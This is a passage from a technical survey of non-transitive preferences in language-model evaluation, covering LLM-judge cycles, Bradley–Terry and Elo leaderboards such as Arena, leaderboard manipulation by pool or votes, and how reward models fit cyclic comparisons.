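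To show that three models form a cycle, all three win rates must be clearly above one half. The evaluator must also allow for the number of groups of three that could have formed a cycle. Twenty models contain 1,140 such groups, so searching them all will likely turn up some cycles by chance if many of the models are closely matched.

Failing to find a cycle does not prove that none exists. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) reverses the usual test by assuming that the models are not transitive and checking whether the data rule this out. For three models, the test finds the smallest change to the observed win rates that would break transitivity, and measures how poorly the changed rates fit the data. If the models have a clear order and all three observed win rates are 55%, confirming transitivity at the 5% significance level takes about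 420 comparisons per pair. At 51%, it takes about 10,600. The test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which public leaderboards don't have.

Some data sets are too small to support any ranking. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, fit the best possible scores to a set of results and calculate how often random results would fit as well. In one example with 16 comparisons among five items, only 28 of the 65,536 possible sets of results fit as well as the observed one. When the results of the same comparisons instead form several incompatible cycles, 90% of random results fit at least as well. On votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the test matches the Bradley–Terry analysis for a group of LLaMA models but gives contrasting evidence for a group of Pythia models. A poor fit means that the data don't establish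 a ranking, though one may still exist.

### Do automatic judges contradict themselves?

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Yi Xu and colleagues, applies the fixed-answer check to two language-model judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers used stored answers from 20 models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. For each pair of answers, they used the probabilities the judge assigned to its possible replies to calculate how likely it was to choose the first answer. They showed the answers in both orders, ran each order twice and averaged the results.

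They then counted how often the judge's preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction were inconsistent. The table gives the results for four groups of models, with and without a rule that treats near-even preferences as ties.

| Models that gave the answers | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
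| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, an early GPT-4 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The higher figures are the paper's main results, but they overstate how often the judges' choices contradicted each other. The tie rule covers probabilities from 47.5% to 52.5%. If the first answer tied with the second and the second tied with the third, but the first beat the third, the researchers counted the triple as inconsistent. A judge with one fixed utility that treats small differences as ties would also produce such triples, because two small differences can add up to one too large to count as a tie. Without ties, only true cycles remain, and these occurred on at most 23 of the 805 instructions.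 A judge that chose at random would produce cycles on about 200.

A judge can produce few cycles and still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few true cycles, but on more than 96% of instructions the order of the answers changed at least one of its preferences. The researchers suspect that once averaging had removed the effect of order, other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided its choices.

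The order of the answers also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. For the three closely matched models, order changed none of its preferences on 217 instructions, and its preferences formed a true cycle on only one of these. They formed 22 cycles on the other 588. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step raised the number of instructions unaffected by order to 301, but also raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of criteria left the number of cycles at 23.

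Despite these contradictions, no three of the 20 models beat each other in a circle when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions. When they instead kept one randomly chosen judgment per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The answers and prompts were the same both times, so the less careful judging must have caused this cycle.

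### Departures from Bradley–Terry are not cycles

Xu and colleagues also define a "soft" measure of non-transitivity. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each of three win rates from the other two, and measures how far the predictions are from the actual rates. For example, GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The formula therefore predicts a win rate of 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, so it may have favored its own answers.

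A departure like this can occur without a cycle or any error by the judge. Suppose three models pass a test 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. Given the first two rates, Bradley–Terry predicts 84% for the last pair. The soft measure is therefore above zero, even though pass/fail results cannot form a cycle.

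The rankings also depended heavily on the baseline. The researchers ranked the 20 models 20 times, each time using a different one as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and pairs of rankings agreed on an average of 61% of positions.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the ranking of two models when there is no cycle. Suppose X always scores 3, while Y scores 2 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, so X beats Y 60% of the time. Against a baseline that always scores 2.5, X wins every comparison and Y wins 40%. Against a baseline that always scores 4, X wins none and Y still wins 40%. Y therefore ranks above X when both are compared with the stronger baseline, even though head-to-head win rates put the four models in a strict order: the stronger baseline, X, the weaker baseline, Y.

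### Newer judges and conflicting criteria

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are now old, so their rates may not apply to current judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of human preferences between long answers, includes a similar check on somewhat newer models. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers excluded triples in which the third comparison could not reveal a contradiction. They still suggest that a newer judge is not necessarily more consistent.

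Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher figure in *ELSPR*, where 67.96% of answers belonged to a non-transitive group when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge. Their method links answers by the judge's preferences and counts every answer that lies on some closed path. If the judge's preference changes when two answers swap places, the method treats them as tied and links them in both directions. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except for one tie between the best and the worst, all seven count as non-transitive.

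Yu and colleagues also trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's preferences. Removing preferences that conflicted with a consistent ranking cut the training data by about 20% and lowered the share of answers in non-transitive groups from 64.28% to 50.50%, though agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6%. The judge's training therefore affects how often its preferences form cycles.

A single language model can also behave like several people who disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests language models' choices for strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X's win rate against Z must be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. Any judge with one fixed ranking of the options and the same kind of random error on each satisfies this condition.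 Every combination of model and data set tested violated it by more than chance would explain, including GPT-OSS 20B on Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. As the title indicates, several rankings predict the choices better than one does.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measurements of language models, including accuracy, running time and answer length, as voters. Each measurement ranks the models consistently, so any cycle in their majority votes must come from disagreement between measurements. The researchers looked for three measurements whose majority votes form a cycle among three models, and found at least one case in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The search favors finding cycles, since any of 20 combinations of measurements could produce one. But the result shows how easily cycles arise when a comparison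 combines different goals, as may happen when one rater values brevity and another values detail.

### What do Arena votes show?

Arena's votes can combine all of these causes. Visitors write their own prompts, the models generate new answers each time, people have different tastes and may contradict themselves, and some pairs of models receive few votes.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined seven tables of win rates, five of them from Arena. Transitivity failed in four. On tasks with images as input, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three image generators also formed a cycle, but with win rates of only 52%, 52% and 51%. The paper gives no vote counts or margins of error, and in three of the seven tables the researchers required only one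 comparison per pair of models. It takes about 2,500 decisive votes for a win rate of 52% to be two standard errors above one half, and about 10,000 for 51%.

All seven tables have a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model more than half the time. This result is more reliable, at least for the image generators, where the top model beat its seven rivals with win rates between 60% and 74%. With only about 100 votes, a 60% win rate is two standard errors above one half. If coin flips decided every contest, a group of eight models would have a Condorcet winner only 6% of the time. But four of the tables include only models with public prices, so their winners might not beat every model on the full leaderboard.

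Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, asks instead whether Bradley–Terry scores can explain Arena votes. Xing starts with 57,477 comparisons of 64 models, drops ties and keeps pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing then converts each win rate to log odds and finds that the best-fitting scores leave 4.2% of the variation unexplained. In 2,000 simulations in which Bradley–Terry scores were exactly right, random error alone left 2.5% unexplained on average and rarely left 4.2% or more (p = 0.008).

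Xing calls the unexplained part cyclic, but it need not contain three models that beat each other in a circle. The pass/fail example would also have an unexplained part. The data can't establish a Condorcet winner, because they cover only 74 of the 496 possible pairs. Xing suggests that people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but warns that combining votes across prompts and people can produce the same pattern.

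In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that votes between related models are more one-sided than their Bradley–Terry scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts for different versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same developer. A smaller set of votes on newer models from 2025 shows the same tendency.

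These ratios make a lead larger without changing which model is ahead, so they don't create cycles. The researchers also tested statistical models with hundreds of extra parameters, including one that allows cycles. These reduced the prediction error on new votes by at most about 0.02%, and they did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on model pairs missing from the training data. If strong, lasting cycles were common on Arena, the statistical model that allows them should have predicted better.

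A single fixed utility could explain the results for related models. If two models tend to do well on the same prompts, the difference between their utilities varies less from prompt to prompt, so the same average lead produces more wins. According to Bakshi and colleagues, a correlation of 0.47 between related models would explain the ratio of 1.37 if unrelated models had no correlation.

In a separate experiment with automatic judges and 200 prompts, the correlation between versions' success rates was 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. But the effect on Arena remained after the researchers allowed scores to vary across 20 topics. Beyond these broad topics, they could not separate the effect of similar answers from the effects of the prompts each pair received or differences between voters.

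### The loop in a clinical trial

Demler and Demler report a clinical trial that avoids some of these problems. Its four arms formed a loop on survival. Length of survival is an objective measure, so disagreement between raters cannot explain the loop. The remaining possible explanations are chance, incomplete follow-up, and differences in the shapes of the survival distributions.

The win ratios were very weak, and the loop may be due to sampling error. With about 6,300 people in each arm and no ties, a win ratio would have to exceed about 1.04 to be two standard errors from parity. If most participants survive, most pairs tie, and the win ratio depends on far fewer people. With 250 deaths per arm, for example, the threshold would be about 1.2.

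However, chance is less likely to produce a loop in a trial than in separate votes. Each arm's participants count in all of its comparisons, so an arm that happens to include healthier people tends to beat all the others. Equally effective arms therefore resemble random dice with unrestricted totals, which rarely form cycles. But if a real loop's margins were much smaller than the sampling error, the same luck would usually keep the loop from appearing in the results. A very weak loop is therefore unlikely to appear whether it is real or due to chance, so observing one gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

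### How to isolate output spread

To show that variation in outputs alone causes a cycle, an experiment must vary the outputs while holding the prompt and rater fixed. Xu and colleagues used one stored answer per model for each instruction, so their experiment could not detect this effect. Arena collects new answers for every vote, but its prompts and voters also vary.

An evaluator could test for cycles directly by drawing 100 answers from each of three models to the same prompt and having one rater sort all 300. Sorting takes a little over 2,000 comparisons and determines the winner in all 30,000 pairs of answers from different models. A ranking contains no contradictions, so any cycle in the resulting win rates would come from the spread of the answers or from the limited number of draws. The evaluator should also have the rater compare some pairs directly, because most results of a sort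 are inferred by assuming transitivity, which could hide contradictions in the rater's judgments.

With 100 answers per model, the standard error of each win rate would be about 4 percentage points if the models are similar. Since the lowest win rate in such a cycle cannot exceed 61.8%, only a strong cycle would be distinguishable from sampling noise. With 1,000 answers per model, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. Collecting that many answers would be practical without human raters if the task had an automatic numerical score, such as the running speed of a generated program.

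## What do Elo and Bradley–Terry leaderboards do with cyclic win rates?

A Bradley–Terry leaderboard turns any set of win rates into a ranking, even when the models beat each other in a cycle. If every pair of models meets equally often, the ranking follows each model's average win rate against the others. In the three-model example, C comes first with 55%, A second with 51% and B last with 44%. This ranking puts C above A and A above B, although A beats C and B beats A head-to-head. It also differs from the order by mean utility, which is C, B, A. With a different schedule or different opponents, any of the three can come first.

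### How the fit works

The data consist of how often each pair of models met and how often each side won. For any set of scores, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each result, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the data. The evaluator chooses the scores that maximize this likelihood. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the evaluator can set the average score to any value.

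At the highest likelihood, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

Σⱼ n(i, j) · W(i, j) = Σⱼ n(i, j) / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))),

where n(i, j) is the number of comparisons between models i and j, and W(i, j) is the win rate in those comparisons.

The appendix of *RankJudge* (2026), a paper on testing automatic judges, gives a standard way to find the scores. The method uses strengths θ(i) = exp(s(i)), which can all start at 1. Each round replaces a model's strength with its wins divided by the sum of n(i, j)/(θ(i) + θ(j)) over its opponents. Suppose each pair in the three-model example meets 100 times and the results match the true win rates. A then wins 102 comparisons, B 88 and C 110. After one round the strengths are 1.02, 0.88 and 1.10, and they settle at about 1.02, 0.85 and 1.14. On the Elo scale, with an average of zero, C has 23 points, A 5 and B −28.

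These scores imply that B beats A 45% of the time, C beats B 57% of the time and A beats C 47% of the time. The true figures are 58%, 70% and 60%, so each fitted rate is 12.7 percentage points too low. The errors are equal because the fit must match each model's total wins. If it gives A too few wins against C, it must give A the same number of extra wins against B, and so on around the cycle.

The same condition explains why the scores rank models by average win rate in a balanced tournament. If one model has a higher score than another, the formula gives it a better than even chance of beating that model and a better chance than that model has against each of the remaining models. Its expected number of wins is therefore higher, and so is its actual number. Q, R and S each win half of their comparisons overall, so they get equal scores.

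In a balanced tournament, Bradley–Terry scores depend only on each model's total number of wins. The common view that beating a strong opponent earns more credit than beating a weak one is true when models face different opponents, because the same number of wins against a harder schedule earns a higher score. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, describes its scores this way.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fit loses information because n models have n(n − 1)/2 win rates but only n − 1 independent score differences. For 100 models, 99 numbers must represent 4,950 win rates. The survey also gives the condition for finite scores to exist: however the models are divided into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. Three models in a cycle always meet this condition, so a cycle never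 makes the calculation fail.

### Ratings that change after every comparison

The original Elo system works differently. It updates two players' ratings after each game instead of fitting all the results at once. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, in *Elo Uncovered*, give the rule for a player with rating R as

R′ = R + K · (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and K sets the size of the step. Chess traditionally uses a K of 16 for masters and 32 for novices.

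With this rule, the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose A, B and C start at zero and meet in three blocks, each long enough for the two players' ratings to settle. If C plays B, then B plays A, then A plays C, the ratings end near 40 for A, −9 for B and −31 for C. If the A–C block comes first, then C–B, then B–A, they end near 56 for C, 0 for B and −56 for A. If the models had true Bradley–Terry scores, repeating the blocks would bring the ratings to those scores. When the win rates are cyclic, each block undoes part of the previous one, however often the sequence repeats.

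Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, replaced Elo updates with a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that the fit converges to the true scores if they exist, while ratings updated one game at a time do not. A, B and C have no true scores, so the fit converges to a compromise.

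### Which pairs meet

Boubdir and colleagues also tested whether Elo preserves transitivity, but they simulated only A against B and B against C. They assumed that A should rank above C if A beat B and B beat C. This test shows whether Elo recovers an assumed order, but it can't reveal a cycle.

When one pair in the three-model example never meets, the fit matches both observed win rates perfectly but can be wrong about the third, which it infers from them.

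| Pairs compared | Ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C–B and B–A | C, B, A | C beats A 76% of the time | 40% |
| B–A and A–C | B, A, C | B beats C 67% of the time | 30% |
| A–C and C–B | A, C, B | A beats B 78% of the time | 42% |

The formula multiplies C's odds against B (7 to 3) by B's odds against A (58 to 42), which gives C odds of about 3.2 to 1 against A. More votes on the same two pairs would make this prediction more precise but not more accurate. The data would show no sign of a problem, because the model fits both of those pairs exactly.

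Each row is also a leaderboard with a fixed baseline, since one model takes part in both comparisons. Changing the baseline changes both the ranking and the winner. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the choice of baseline also changed the rankings of 20 real models.

An uneven schedule can change the ranking even if every pair plays. If A and C meet less than about 36% as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks the models C, B, A. Above that threshold, it ranks them C, A, B.

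Real schedules can be much more uneven. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports win rates and comparison counts for 12 models. It lists 3,053 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, but only 30 between Gemini Pro and Llama 2 13B. The site deliberately collected more votes on closely matched models, whose order is harder to establish.

Their table also contains a cycle. Mixtral 8x7B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 51% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time, and Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time. These rates come from 869, 351 and 744 comparisons, so each lead is about one standard error or less and could easily be due to chance.

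### Which models are in the pool

Giving every pair equal weight corrects for an uneven schedule, but the ranking still depends on which models take part. If another developer enters near-copies of A that perform the same as A and split their comparisons with it evenly, the average win rates change as follows.

| Pool | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 51.0% | 44.0% | 55.0% | C |
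| One copy of A added | 50.7% | 48.7% | 50.0% | A |
| Two copies of A added | 50.5% | 51.0% | 47.5% | B |

Each copy of A raises B's score because B beats A, and lowers C's score because A beats C. With two copies in the pool, B moves from last place to first, though its outputs and pairwise win rates have not changed. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, extra opponents would not change the true score differences between the original models.

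In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each target model, they looked for the model whose copies would help the target most, then added as many as ten copies of it along with its results. Most targets rose by one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

Part of this effect may come from chance. The data average only about 70 votes per pair, so a typical win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Copying a model's results also copies its lucky and unlucky votes, whereas real near-copies would collect new ones, and the search then selects the copies that help most. The experiment shows that the ranking is sensitive to the pool, but not how much of that sensitivity would remain with more data.

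Votes on other models can also change a model's rank. If enough people vote for B against C to lower C's win rate against B from 70% to 61%, C's average falls to 50.5% and A takes first place with 51%, though A's own results haven't changed. Fleisig and colleagues simulated dishonest voters who use this effect and also vote for the model they want to promote whenever it appears. With up to 10,000 extra votes, the most effective strategy raised some models by 20 places.

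A leaderboard can prevent new entrants from changing existing scores by using a fixed pool of opponents. *JP-TL-Bench* scores each candidate against the same 20 models in a separate fit, but the score still depends on which 20 models the developers chose.

### More data can confirm the wrong order

Bradley–Terry scores can also disagree with mean utility without a cycle. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three robot policies (models that control a robot). Each task has ten subgoals, and the score is the share that the robot completes. An erratic policy scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A steady policy scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. A weak policy scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

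The steady policy has the highest mean, 0.85, compared with 0.7 for the erratic policy and 0.3 for the weak one. But the erratic policy beats the steady one 70% of the time. If ties count as half a win, the erratic and steady policies each have a 70% win rate against the weak one. The average win rates are 70% for the erratic policy, 50% for the steady one and 30% for the weak one.

A balanced Bradley–Terry fit puts the erratic policy about 100 Elo points above the steady one, which contradicts the order of their means. More data does not correct this. Increasing the number of comparisons per pair from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the gap from about 30 points to about 3, but the gap stays at about 100.

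Correcting for sampling error doesn't help, because sampling error doesn't cause the wrong rankings. Badithela and colleagues resampled the data and accepted a ranking only when the confidence intervals did not overlap. With 1,000 comparisons, one version of the fit still gave a wrong ranking in five of six runs and reached no firm ranking in the sixth. Averaging the policies' scores directly gives the right order.

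However, whether the order is wrong depends on how much each score is worth. If an unfinished task has no value, the erratic policy is better, because it completes all ten subgoals 70% of the time and the steady policy never does.

### Scores and progress on RoboArena

RoboArena is a public evaluation in which people at different sites compare robot policies and record each policy's progress on the task. Badithela and colleagues list Bradley–Terry scores and mean progress for 15 policies, eight of which have more than 500 comparisons.

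| Policy | Bradley–Terry score | Mean progress | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.639 ± 0.140 | 0.476 | 564 |
| π0-FAST | 0.502 ± 0.133 | 0.455 | 739 |
| PG-FSQ | 0.283 ± 0.132 | 0.418 | 762 |
| PG-Diff | 0.262 ± 0.133 | 0.404 | 751 |
| PG-FAST-Specialist | 0.202 ± 0.126 | 0.429 | 953 |
| PG-FAST | 0.179 ± 0.128 | 0.432 | 951 |
| π0 | −0.136 ± 0.128 | 0.351 | 1,009 |
| PG-Bin | −3.525 ± 0.234 | 0.047 | 629 |

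The two measures agree on the first two and last two places. In the middle, PG-FSQ and PG-Diff have higher scores than the two PG-FAST policies but made less progress on average. These differences are too small to establish a conflict between the measures. The four scores differ by at most 0.104, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Badithela and colleagues' method, which compares mean progress directly, can't distinguish these four policies either.

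Policies with few comparisons show larger disagreements. The policy FB-285k ranks 13th by score but fifth by mean progress, after 12 comparisons. FB-195k ranks fourth by score after eight comparisons, with an uncertainty of ±0.737.

The researchers also found a ranking error in a smaller set of four policies. After 1,200 evaluations, the standard fit ranked PG-Diff above π0-FAST, while their own method, using all the data, ranked π0-FAST higher with 90% confidence. π0-FAST also has the higher score in the table, which suggests that the standard fit's error was due to chance.

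RoboArena therefore doesn't show that erratic policies gain rank in practice. Even a clear conflict could have other explanations, because people may prefer a policy for its speed or smoothness as well as its progress. Badithela and colleagues accept that Bradley–Terry scores are useful for chatbots, whose answers have no precise measure of quality. They object to using preferences in place of a direct measure when one is available.

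### How Arena computes its scores

According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena, previously LMArena, counts a tie as one win and one loss in its Bradley–Terry fit and counts each decisive vote twice. This is equivalent to counting a tie as half a win for each model.

The site then corrects for its uneven schedule by weighting votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 each vote has been weighted in inverse proportion to how often that kind of comparison appears. Each vote on a rarely compared pair counts for more, but the weighting also makes the scores less precise. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, says the reweighting keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are.

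This claim is reasonable if the goal is the score that a balanced tournament would give. But weights cannot supply results for pairs that never met, such as a new model and one the site had already retired. They also don't change which models are in the pool. The site still counts comparisons with retired models as evidence of the remaining models' strength, so if win rates form cycles, retired models also influence which model comes first.

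Arena can add other terms to the formula. LMArena's released ranking software includes an extension that controls for style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French leaderboard Compar:IA, explains how this kind of extension works. For each comparison, the fit takes the difference between the two answers in features such as length and formatting, multiplies it by a coefficient estimated from the votes, and adds the result to the formula. The model scores then reflect what is left after accounting for these differences.

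In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes it collects by turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. A term for position can remove a cycle caused by the placement of the answers, but not one caused by variation in their quality.

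The leaderboard shows each model's rank by score and the range of ranks consistent with its confidence interval. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose whole interval lies above its own. With enough votes on A, B and C, each range would shrink to a single rank, with C first, A second and B third, and the leaderboard would not show that A beats C 60% of the time.

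The site's Agent Arena ranking, launched in June 2026, uses votes along with signals such as file downloads, retries and how well a model follows corrections.

### What a misspecified fit still measures

Chiang and colleagues, who founded Arena, allowed for the possibility that win rates don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They define the scores they want to estimate as the ones that fit best when every pair of models has equal weight. These scores exist whether or not the formula is correct. They also calculate confidence intervals with a "sandwich" estimator, which remains valid in large samples even when the formula is wrong.

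An appendix to *Chatbot Arena* defines a score as an average that depends smoothly on the table of win rates. This score equals the usual one when the Bradley–Terry formula holds, and it is still well defined and keeps its statistical guarantees when the formula fails or the win rates are not transitive.

This reply is a sound defense of the statistics. In the three-model example, C has the highest average win rate against the other two, and a confidence interval around its score expresses uncertainty about a real quantity. C is the best choice for someone who needs one model to compete against an unknown member of that pool.

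But the reply doesn't justify everything people infer from the scores. The confidence interval covers error from the limited number of votes, but not the error in predicting an individual contest, which was 12.7 percentage points for every pair in the example, or the change in score when the pool changes. The average win rate also doesn't estimate mean utility.

### Could a developer gain rank by changing the spread of outputs?

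In principle, a developer can raise a model's average win rate while lowering its mean score. Suppose C's developer replaces C with a model that scores 2.1 with probability 0.6 and 4.1 with probability 0.4. The mean score falls from 3.0 to 2.9, but the new model beats A 64% of the time and B 70% of the time, so its average win rate is 67%, compared with 55% for C. It would win only 40% of comparisons with C.

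The new model gains because it narrowly beats the other models' most common outputs and rarely produces outputs much better than it needs to win. To build such a model, a developer needs detailed knowledge of the opponents. A large pool gives the developer less to exploit because its outputs cover the whole range of quality.

Spread still matters in a simpler case, where more of it helps weaker models and hurts stronger ones. Suppose the developer's model and the typical opponent both have normally distributed utilities, and the opponent's have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model's mean is −0.5, raising its standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.5 increases its win rate from 33% to 39%. If its mean is 0.5, the same change lowers its win rate from 67% to 61%.

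This can reverse the order of two good models even without a cycle. A consistent model with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 beats the typical opponent 67% of the time, while an erratic one with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.5 beats it only 65% of the time.

Small changes could matter at the top of a leaderboard. For a model with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, reducing the standard deviation by 10% adds about 11 Elo points against the typical opponent, which is more than the seven points that separated the top two models on Arena in the November 2026 ranking described earlier. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena.

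Developers can change the spread, for example by adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Lowering it usually makes a model's answers more alike, though it can also change their average quality. Arena's policy lets developers test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and receive the results privately, so a developer could try different settings and release the version that scores best.

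The tests may be too imprecise for fine adjustments. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each version. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 11 Elo points even if the opponents' scores are known exactly, so a gain of 11 points would be hard to distinguish from luck. Arena also marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

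No study described here shows a developer gaining rank this way. The AnyRank example proves it is possible, but its policies are artificial, and the RoboArena results are too uncertain to confirm it. Fleisig and colleagues tested manipulations that change the votes, the prompts or the pool, but not the target model's outputs. A direct test would enter one model at several temperatures, collect many thousands of votes for each version, and have the same raters score individual answers. If a version rose in the ranking while its mean score stayed the same or fell, the change in spread would be the likely cause.

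## What happens when a reward model is trained on such comparisons?

A reward model gives every output a number, so the models being compared can be ranked by mean reward even when their win rates form a cycle. This ranking isn't always right. In the three-model example, any of the three can have the highest mean reward, depending on which one supplied most of the training answers.

### The usual pipeline

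Most developers who train on comparisons use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) divides RLHF into two stages. In the first, raters choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is usually a language model that reads a complete answer and outputs one number, often computed from its internal state at the last token (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

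In the second stage, the developer trains the language model to increase

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart, and τ sets the price of moving.

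### What the fitted reward measures

Fix one prompt, and let D be the distribution that supplies the training answers. Let P(y, z) be the probability that a rater prefers y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). With unlimited data and a free choice of reward for every answer, the first stage minimizes

L(r) = −E[P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where y and z are independent draws from D.

Consider what happens when the reward of one answer y rises slightly. In pairs where y comes first, the loss falls at the rate P(y, z) · (1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))). In pairs where y comes second, it rises at the rate (1 − P(y, z)) · σ(r(y) − r(z)). Adding the two and averaging over z gives a total rate of

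D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

At the minimum this is zero, so for every answer y in the training data

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E[P(y, z)].

The left side is the answer's win rate against D as predicted by the fitted rewards, and the right side is its actual win rate against D. Munos and colleagues prove the equation in an appendix. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Bradley–Terry leaderboards satisfy the same condition, with models in place of answers.

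The left side increases with r(y), so the fitted rewards rank answers by their win rates against D. Under one fixed utility, a better answer has a higher win rate against D, so the rewards put single answers in the right order. But a model's mean reward also depends on the gaps between rewards, which the order of the answers doesn't determine.

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the true scores satisfy the equation for every D, and the reward gaps are right. Otherwise the fit gets some pairs wrong, and its errors cancel only on average over D. Munos and colleagues prove that the reward gaps must then change with D. They take an answer from a pair that the fit gets wrong, raise its share of the training data and halve the share of every other answer. The errors then no longer cancel, so the old rewards don't satisfy the equation for the new D.

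*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the same dependence in terms of pairs. The fitted reward is the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the raters' preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A developer who collects many comparisons between mediocre answers gets a reward that is most accurate on those comparisons.

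### Raters who make no mistakes

A rater who always picks the answer with the higher utility doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats such a rater as the ideal case and describes the Bradley–Terry formula as a common assumption about people whose choices are noisy. An error-free rater picks the better answer with probability 1, but under Bradley–Terry any finite difference in rewards gives a probability below 1. Widening the difference always improves the fit slightly, so the best-fitting rewards grow without bound.

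In practice, the developer stops training early or adds a penalty on large rewards. The comparisons supply the order of the answers, and this regularization determines the gaps. Suppose the developer adds λ/2 times the average squared reward of the training answers to the loss. At the new minimum,

λ · r(y) = F_D(u(y)) − E[σ(r(y) − r(z))],

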